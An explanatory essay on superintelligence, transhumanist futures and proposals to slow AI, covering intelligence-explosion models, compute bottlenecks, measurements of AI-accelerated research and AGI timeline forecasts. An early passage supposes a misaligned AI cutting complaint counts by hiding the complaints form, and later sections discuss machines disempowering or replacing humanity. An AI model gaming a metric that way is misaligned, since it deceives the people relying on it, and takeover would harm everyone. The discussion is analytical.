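# Superintelligence, a Trans-Human Future, and Whether Fear Should Slow AI

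## What do superintelligence, a trans-human future and slowing AI mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual domain. Many of the largest AI organisations are aiming at the step before it, a machine about as able as a person. People who expect them to go further disagree about what would follow. Some foresee much longer lives and an end to most work, while others foresee human extinction or a world in which humans as they are now no longer make the important decisions. Many people who hear such forecasts want governments to slow or stop AI development.

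The dispute reached the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Sam Altman of its competitor OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, answered that such worries were "not a reason to pause its further development", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

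### Machines as able as people, and abler

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. For example, a single program might keep a firm's accounts, learn the work of its legal department and plan its office move, each about as well as the people who do those jobs now. Sources differ on which people to compare the system with. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median person, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), expert surveys often ask instead about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical worker. So two people can agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

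The term "superintelligence" has a similar problem. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave the classic definition, an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people in almost every field, from scientific invention to good judgement and dealing with others. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. Genewein and colleagues set a stricter test. Their example of a superintelligence is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in a tenth of the time or less.

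AI systems already outdo people at particular tasks, most strikingly in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch. But proving theorems is only one domain, and Genewein and colleagues don't count AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superintelligence for the same reason. Theorem proving is also unusually convenient for AI because, unlike advising a government during a famine, it starts with an exact question and a computer can check the answer.

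Hendrycks and colleagues divide human cognition into ten abilities and give each of them ten points out of a hundred. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57 overall, with all ten points for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Newer models would score differently, but even a machine that settled every open conjecture would get only ten points for mathematics. Such uneven ability may still matter a good deal, because AI research is partly mathematics, and a machine that excels at it could help to build one with other abilities that are just as strong.

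That possibility is called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research better. A modest example is an AI model creating or selecting the training data for its successor, which Genewein and colleagues think is plausibly happening already. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that results when the returns to this process do not shrink fast enough to stop it. Suppose that one generation of AI takes a year to design the next, that generation takes six months, the one after it three, and so on. Any number of generations would then fit inside two years. There is no explosion if each generation takes longer than the last because the easy discoveries have run out.

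*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes a 1965 text by the mathematician I. J. Good, who thought the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Work on that condition is now called alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. For example, if a manager tells an AI system to reduce customer complaints, an aligned system would improve the product, while a misaligned one might reduce the number of complaints by hiding the complaints form.

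### From Huxley's transhumanism to Vinge's posthuman era

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond current human biological limits. This is a value judgment, so someone can hold it without expecting superintelligence. Its best-known statement is *Transhumanism*, a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, which the journal *Ethics in Progress* reprinted in 2015. Huxley described human life so far as "a wretched makeshift, rooted in ignorance". He believed that the whole species could rise above it, and he called this belief transhumanism, or "man remaining man, but transcending himself". In the essay, which does not mention computers, he proposed to achieve this through better education and surroundings, a policy to restrain population growth, and techniques for spiritual development that people could learn much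 as they learn to dance.

Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" but probably did not invent it. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme*, found it in a May 1939 lecture by the French engineer Jean Coutrot, who used it in several senses, one of them close to Huxley's. A Canadian essayist, W. D. Lighthall, wrote of the transhumanism of Saint Paul in 1940. Huxley's first attested use is in a 1951 lecture, quoted on the website Critical Posthumanism, in which he spoke of "humanity attempting to overcome its limitations". Many writers give 1927 instead because they confuse the first edition of one of his books with the revised edition published thirty years later. Coutrot was a friend of Julian's brother Aldous, so the word may have passed between them in either direction. Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone will settle the matter.

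Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, made the link to machines in a 1993 essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He argued that animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can try out a course of action in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds greater than human would speed up progress again by a comparable step, and part of that progress would be creating still greater minds at ever shorter intervals. Vinge called this point the Singularity, because human models of the future stop working there, and he called what lies beyond it the "Post-Human era".

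He saw four routes to it. One is computers that "wake up", and the other three include human beings: large networks that wake up together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the pair counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. The essay's abstract sets a shorter limit of thirty years, which ran out in 2023, but the 2030 limit has not yet passed. He based the forecast largely on the steady growth of computer hardware, and he acknowledged that it could fail. If single brain cells compute far more than most researchers believed, the machines of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and the Singularity might never come. He admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen afterward. His analogy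 with evolution shows that a new kind of mind once sped up change enormously, but a single case is weak support for a general rule.

### Four trans-human futures

A trans-human future is one in which unmodified humans are no longer the most capable beings or the ones who make the decisions. At least four quite different outcomes fit that description.

In one kind of trans-human future, technology enhances people, who remain biological and recognisably themselves. Their memories might improve, or their bodies might stop ageing. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) think it plausible that neither ageing nor local accidents would limit the human lifespan soon after superintelligence appears.

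In another future, people might merge with machines through implants that connect the brain to a computer, or copy themselves into software that reproduces their minds. Bostrom and colleagues allow that the very long lives they describe might be digital. Smarter machines would not automatically lead to either future. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or upload brains.

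A third possibility is that people stay alive and unaltered but machines are in charge. A commentary in UnHerd expressed the common fear that machines might become "the masters of the human species". Their rule need not be harsh. Vinge imagined the new minds treating unaltered humans kindly and perhaps even letting them feel like the masters.

Finally, machines might replace people altogether. Most people who discuss this outcome consider it a catastrophe. A minority believe AI would be a fitting heir to humanity even if humans disappeared, a view called successionism.

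People can welcome one of these and dread another, as Vinge did. The best he could ask for was that humans should "become their own successors", a hope for enhancement or merging, and he wrote that one of his own wishes might be to join the new gods. He counted extinction among the bad endings but thought it might not be the worst. Humanlike minds might survive only as components of larger ones, with some of these components so single-minded that a person like that would now be in a mental hospital. A patient with a fatal illness may long for enhancement but fear replacement. A committed democrat may accept better memories but oppose government by machine, however kind. A poll that asked such people whether they favour a "trans-human future" would show very little about which changes they want and which they fear.

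The outcomes also overlap. If only some people can afford enhancement, they may end up governing the rest, and one of Vinge's early readers warned of "a rather sinister elite". Merging can also gradually become replacement. Vinge argued that a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he asked what fellow-feeling the later being could have with the person it started from. Someone who thinks it would have none will regard what a transhumanist considers a long life as a slow kind of death.

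### Four ways to slow AI, and two kinds of fear

"Slow down" covers several policies. A ban is a prohibition with no fixed end date, although it may end when stated conditions are met. A pause temporarily stops the development of AI above some level of capability. Pacing slows the work without stopping it. Licensing requires a developer to get official approval before building or releasing a system, as drug companies must for medicines. It may cause almost no delay if approval is quick, but it amounts to a ban if approval is never given.

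One American bill shows how easily these ideas are confused. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented it in September 2026. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval before anyone deploys such a system. Sanders summed this up as "slow it down", but the ban would be permanent and the pause has no fixed end date. The bill's definition of superintelligence, as Fortune gives it, is also broader than Bostrom's, since it includes any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even one that doesn't excel in nearly every field.

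Amodei and Altman have both called instead for a slower pace of development, as ABC News reported in *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Such pacing is compatible with eventually building superintelligence. Kratsios, in his reply at the Security Council, rejected both a pause and a new structure of global governance, though governments could adopt either one without the other.

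"Fear" can mean a feeling, such as dread of a machine that outthinks its makers, or an estimate of danger, which comes with a probability and reasons that other people can challenge. The usual estimate in this debate is the catastrophe probability, or p(doom), which is the chance that building superintelligence kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Elon Musk's remark, quoted in UnHerd, that AI developers are "summoning the demon" conveys the feeling but gives no estimate. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who supports the Sanders bill in a personal capacity, gave an estimate when he called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. His estimate may be wrong, but critics can ask how he reached it.

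How afraid people feel often doesn't match how likely they think the danger is. Someone can be calm about a danger they put at one in three, or lie awake over one they put at one in a million. Finding an emotion behind a belief also doesn't refute the belief. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, suggested that the inventor Ray Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity because he is afraid of dying, which would mean that fear can motivate optimists too. The quality of a forecast depends on the evidence for it, whether it comes from Kurzweil or from someone who is afraid of the machines.

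### The chain of questions

Once the terms are separated, the dispute becomes a series of questions, and people stop at different ones. The first is whether machines could become superintelligent at all. Anyone who is sure they could not has little reason to consider the rest. The second is whether it would happen within a few years or so late that present laws would be irrelevant. The third is whether the result would be bad, and the answer depends on which of the four outcomes is assumed.

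Under the precautionary principle, serious possible harm justifies restraint before anyone has proved the harm. This is one way to treat a well-founded fear as a reason for restraint, though the principle doesn't specify how serious or how likely the harm has to be.

A person-affecting view judges a choice only by its effects on people who already exist, and delaying superintelligence could mean that some of them die before a cure arrives. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who care greatly about their own survival may want superintelligence soon enough to benefit from it. An impersonal view counts everyone who might ever exist, so a wait of some years can seem worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction even slightly.

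It is unclear whether anyone can delay AI. Training and running AI takes computing power, or compute, which gives governments something physical to restrict. But computing power may build up while they hold development back, and this compute overhang could allow a sudden jump in AI's abilities when the work resumes. Vinge gave up hope of delay because he thought competition would carry the work forward even if every government were in "deadly fear" of the posthuman era, which he expected could be "pretty bad". He thought a law against the work would only ensure that someone else got there first.

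## Can machines become superintelligent by improving themselves?

Vinge expected greater minds to create still greater ones at ever shorter intervals. I. J. Good had made the case almost three decades earlier, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

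Most of this is true by definition, but "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, and may take a long time to do it. Suppose a machine builds a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor builds one 5 percent better, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines would keep improving forever but never become even 25 percent better than the original.

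In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke the argument into steps that people can dispute one at a time. The first is that there will be AI as intelligent as humans. The second is that, if so, there will be AI more intelligent than any human. The third is that, if that happens, there will be superintelligence, which he defined as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step. He also added the condition "absent defeaters", since a war, a ban or a loss of interest could stop the process, so someone who expects governments to outlaw the research can still accept his argument.

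### What the argument needs

For machines to become superintelligent by improving themselves, human-level AI has to be possible. Chalmers reasoned that the brain is a physical system, so a sufficiently detailed simulation of it should behave the same way. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, so engineers, who have some, should be able to match it. Some critics, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, believe the brain does something that no computer can reproduce, in which case the simulation would fail. The argument from evolution also doesn't show how soon engineers will succeed, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals.

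The method that produces human-level AI must also be one that can be extended to produce greater intelligence. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't produce a superintelligence by putting more effort into it. Scanning a brain and running it as software might not extend either if nobody understood how the scanned brain worked. Machine learning looks more promising, because bigger systems and better algorithms have kept producing more capable models.

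Training on human writing does not limit models to human ability, at least in mathematics. In 2026, the proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem and many of the manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch contained results that human mathematicians had not found. This may not extend to research that is harder to check. A computer can check a proof, but there is no comparable way for a model to learn whether a five-year research programme was worth starting.

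To improve itself, a machine has to be able to design its successor. A system that matches people at every intellectual task can do this by definition, because AI research is one of those tasks. A system that matches people at only some tasks might do part of the research, and its effect on the pace of research would depend on how much the remaining human work slows the process.

Finally, the returns from self-improvement must not shrink too quickly, which is the hardest condition to assess without numbers. Chalmers relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The machines that improve by 10, 5 and 2.5 percent fail this condition, though they meet all the others.

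### A model of the feedback

Let A be the level of AI software, for example the amount of useful research a model can do on a fixed set of chips. A simple model makes the growth rate of A proportional to A to the power k:

growth rate of A = c × A^k

Here c is a constant that sets the initial pace. The exponent k combines two opposing effects. Better software does research faster, but researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. If research speeds up in proportion to A^a while new ideas become harder to find in proportion to A^b, then k = a − b. Each doubling of A takes 2^(−k) times as long as the one before.

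Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these times:

| k | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 6 months | 21 months | 121 months |

At k = 0.2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would fit inside 47 months. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that nothing physical can grow to infinity in a finite time, though they think a strong acceleration is possible. So k cannot stay positive forever. It might fall below zero after two doublings, which would hardly count as an explosion, or after twenty, when the software would be a million times better.

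In the bottom row, where k is −0.2, there is no explosion and each doubling takes longer than the last, but the software still becomes a thousand times better in about ten years. Superintelligence could therefore still be possible without an intelligence explosion.

Ideas do get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is less of an obstacle to an intelligence explosion than it sounds. Density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so each doubling raised the number of researchers needed by only about 15 percent. If each doubling had also doubled the amount of research being done, research would have grown much faster than the amount needed.

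For AI software, economists usually estimate r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research, and its effort rises in step with A, then k equals 1 − 1/r, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.

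With that middle value, k is about 0.17 and ten doublings would take a little over three years. They would take 15 months at the top of the range and about nine thousand years at the bottom. The historical record can't narrow this range much, because the number of researchers and the amount of compute grew together and it is hard to tell which caused the progress. The central estimate points slightly towards an explosion, but it deserves little weight.

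### Compute and the choice of experiments

The model also leaves out the compute that AI researchers need to test their ideas. Thinking faster doesn't supply more of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on the company's own research, describes compute as a limit that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear.

A common way to include this limit is to treat labour and experimental compute as equally important, so that quadrupling labour only doubles research output. This halves a, the gain from better researchers. If the middle estimate of r didn't already include the limit, including it would lower k from 0.17 to about −0.33, and ten doublings would take more than seventeen years. Whether there is an explosion could therefore depend on how much compute limits research.

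There are two main replies. The first is that companies keep buying chips, though this makes the process depend on factories and power stations as well as software. The second is that a better researcher wastes fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill, which researchers call taste, in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems on tasks such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI system under test planned the experiments and drew conclusions from them. A separate AI system, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single high-end chip for up to 40 hours of chip time.

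The same rules applied to 24 human experts, who were not allowed to use AI for planning or interpretation. At least two of them attempted each problem, and models were compared with the expert who made the best attempt. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

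A multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect on these problems as making the chip more than twice as fast, so it answers the objection about compute. But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of the compute used, and found that models have improved at a steady rate since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months. The newest models reach an expert's result much faster than earlier ones did, but their lead in the quality of the final result has grown no faster than before.

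The problems were also deliberately easy to score and gave quick feedback. Putting the recent trend into an existing forecasting model raised the estimated probability of an explosion driven by taste alone from 51 to 88 percent. The higher figure assumes that the trend will continue and that results from eight problems, each small enough to run on one chip, carry over to work that takes thousands of chips.

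### Work that resists automation

If AI makes 90 percent of a job instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, the job gets only ten times faster. Any further speedup has to come from the remaining tenth. In AI research, that tenth is likely to include deciding which questions are worth asking.

Estimates based on code show how hard this is to measure. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argued that this implies coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

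A reader of Kwa's post raised a further difficulty. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work, then faster coding could at most double code output. An eightfold rise means either that code can partly replace the other work or that people are writing code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. For example, they might be trying many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

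OpenAI examined whether its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them and published the results in November in a sequel to its September report, subtitled *The Jagged Frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

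These rises are steep for seven months, but they cover the tasks that people chose to hand over. According to OpenAI's September figures, people kept the high-level planning, which made up a minimal share of the agents' output. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention.

Machines have been slower to learn how to judge research proposals than to acquire some other skills. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers tended to agree. They estimated that a human researcher would agree with the answers counted as correct 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found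 that progress had clearly accelerated on several measures of AI ability, but cautioned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

These results don't show that models will keep failing at the remaining tasks for long. A model that prefers different proposals from the experts might be right, since the test measures agreement with people, not whether the research succeeds. The objection is strong against the claim that an intelligence explosion could happen today without people, but it weakens as models complete more of the tasks.

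### Is intelligence one thing?

Intelligence may not be something that can explode. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is a mistake to rank all minds on one scale from mice to superintelligence, and that what people can do depends much more on their tools and institutions than on their brains. They predict that AI will never do much better than trained people with simple tools at some tasks, such as forecasting elections, because much of the error comes from chance.

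The feedback model needs only an ability to do AI research that also improves that ability, not a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers built a version of his argument around this narrower kind of capacity, but that version no longer guarantees superintelligence. An explosion in research skill would produce a system that excels in nearly every domain only if its other abilities rose too, or if the system could work out how to add them. Machines have overtaken mathematicians while judging proposals worse than the average safety researcher, which suggests that abilities can develop unevenly, at least for a while.

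### Tools that already improve tools

The philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts that AI will bring sudden change. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* and a companion piece on machines that improve machines, he argues that technology has always helped to build the next generation of technology. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who gave the chip maker Intel as an example in 2010. Intel uses its own chips to design faster ones, and the company is already superhuman in the sense that no individual could do what it does. Yet its growth slowed as it got larger.

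Vinding then asks what would happen if a million times as many programmers suddenly appeared. Hardware production and energy would soon become the new bottlenecks, and removing them would mean improving the entire economy. An explosion of intelligence would therefore have to be an explosion of the economy, which he thinks is unlikely given recent trends in economic growth and hardware. He accepts that AI may gradually come to dominate the future, but thinks this could take many decades or even centuries.

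One weakness of the Intel example is that the company's faster chips still had to be improved by human engineers, who stayed much the same and could not be copied. Growiec and Prettner consider this the essential difference, because once machines can do all the work, including research, an economy can add workers by adding computers. Even so, they expect economic growth to rise towards the rate at which the world accumulates computing hardware, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. Output would then double roughly every three years, which would be extraordinary but far slower than software that doubles every few weeks.

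Vinding's argument is therefore more convincing about the economy than about software. A thousandfold improvement in software might be possible on existing chips, but nobody has shown whether it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a similar distinction between inventing a method and using it. New technology spreads as fast as people and institutions change their habits, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Electric motors, for instance, did little for productivity until factories rebuilt their floors around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy in the same slow way.

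AI companies, however, are unusual users of AI. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the heaviest users' bills reached $23,000 a day in November. A feedback loop inside one company can run before hospitals and courts adopt its products. Slow adoption would still limit the company's income, and therefore its money for chips, and would delay most of the effects on everyone else.

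### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct attempt to measure the whole self-improvement loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on compute, staffing, AI use and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

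METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

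METR's staff guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the central question here. METR also found that AI could not yet, entirely by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

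In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Many well-informed people had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights another METR finding, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That bears directly on k, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis too.

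In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves would have to work. A model's ability depends on both algorithms and training compute. Compute was not growing any faster, so she reasoned that algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to achieve that. She raised the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

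Cotra expects this to compound, and her naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also shows steep diminishing returns, because researchers have to work ten times as fast to double the pace of progress. If the same relation held, they would have to work a hundred times as fast to quadruple it. AI might make that possible, but the gains from automation would have to keep growing very quickly just to maintain the acceleration.

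The acceleration may also be a single step. When machines take over work that people used to do, research speeds up even if k is negative, then begins to slow again as new ideas get harder to find. METR measured a period when machines were still taking over this work. The model describes what happens after they have taken over all of it, and no company has reached that point.

It would take a long time to tell the two cases apart from benchmark scores. At k = 0.2 the growth rate rises by about 15 percent with each doubling of the software, and at k = −0.2 it falls by about 13 percent. METR's confidence interval is far too wide to reveal a change of that size. After five doublings, when the software would be 32 times better, the difference would be obvious, because the growth rate would have doubled in one case and halved in the other. If the first doubling took six months, all five would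 take almost two years at k = 0.2 and more than three at k = −0.2.

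## When might superintelligence arrive?

Most forecasts are for a milestone before superintelligence, such as AGI or a machine that can take over all of a company's programming. Superintelligence might then follow within months if there is an intelligence explosion, or take decades if there isn't.

Forecasters also mean different things by "arrive". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when it is widely used, and when it measurably changes the economy. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

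### Surveys of experts

The most quoted dates come from surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, defines this as unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), and 2060 in the 2022 survey, according to RAND. It moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT was released.

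Grace and colleagues also asked when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. The median answer was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 median for tasks. The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. RAND attributes the later date partly to the time it takes to adopt machines, but the definition concerns what people could build, whether or not anyone uses it. Respondents probably picture something harder when they think of whole jobs. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers and showing how widely they vary, which would make 2047 look much less certain.

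Forecasts for easier milestones aren't always earlier. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a 2012–2013 survey on when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave even odds of this happening by 2040–2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

In a newer survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in April and May 2026 when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts'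 median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, said 2047.

The 2050 estimate excludes the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that chance moves the date by which AGI is as likely as not to the late 2050s. These experts had seen the AI agents of early 2026 and had thought about the subject at some length. In the first three rounds, they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

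### Forecasting platforms

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, give much earlier dates. Its main question on the subject, by Barnett (2020), is when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The median forecast was about 2070 in 2020, 2055 in January 2022 and October 2033 in October 2025. It had reached 2032 by April 2026, as Growiec and Prettner note, and was 15 April 2030 in late 2026.

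To count as general AI in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question copied from another forecasting site, a single system has to pass several tests that at least some humans can pass. One is a two-hour conversation in which judges deliberately try to tell the machine from a person. Passing these tests is a much lower bar than outperforming most professionals in every office job. Metaculus also has a question about a "weakly general" system, with still easier requirements. In October 2025, the forecast date for that system was August 2027, six years before the date for the general one.

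RAND suspects that this is a regular bias, because platforms need checkable criteria, and narrow criteria are easier to meet. The people who choose to answer may also be unusually enthusiastic about technology. Metaculus has a good record on settled questions, but most of those were short-term. The definition explains part of the twenty-year gap between the Metaculus and expert panel forecasts, but probably not all of it. RAND notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

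### Extrapolating task length and compute

A third method extrapolates a trend. METR measures how long software tasks take human professionals, then finds the task length at which AI models succeed in half of their attempts. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, puts the doubling time since mid-2024 at four months.

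If the current length is H₀, the doubling time is D and the milestone requires length H, the wait is

D × log₂(H / H₀)

Half the time is too unreliable for replacing staff, so it makes sense to start from a stricter figure. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes 80 percent of the time. Assuming a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year, and that this length doubles at the same pace, the formula gives these dates:

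| Length required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One week | mid-2027 | mid-2028 |
| One year | mid-2029 | late 2031 |
| Three years | end of 2029 | late 2032 |

Nobody knows which row to use. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, cut his requirement for automated programming from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That change alone brings the date forward by six months in the first column and eleven in the second.

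The measure may also overstate AI's abilities. Wiblin points out that the tasks are clearly specified programming work, which AI does unusually well, and that the people METR timed had never seen the code before. An employee who knew the code might need a tenth of the time. By July 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, so the trend has become harder to follow.

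AI progress on ordinary office work has been slower but broader. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most such tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. But success meant "minimally sufficient quality", which is far short of superintelligence.

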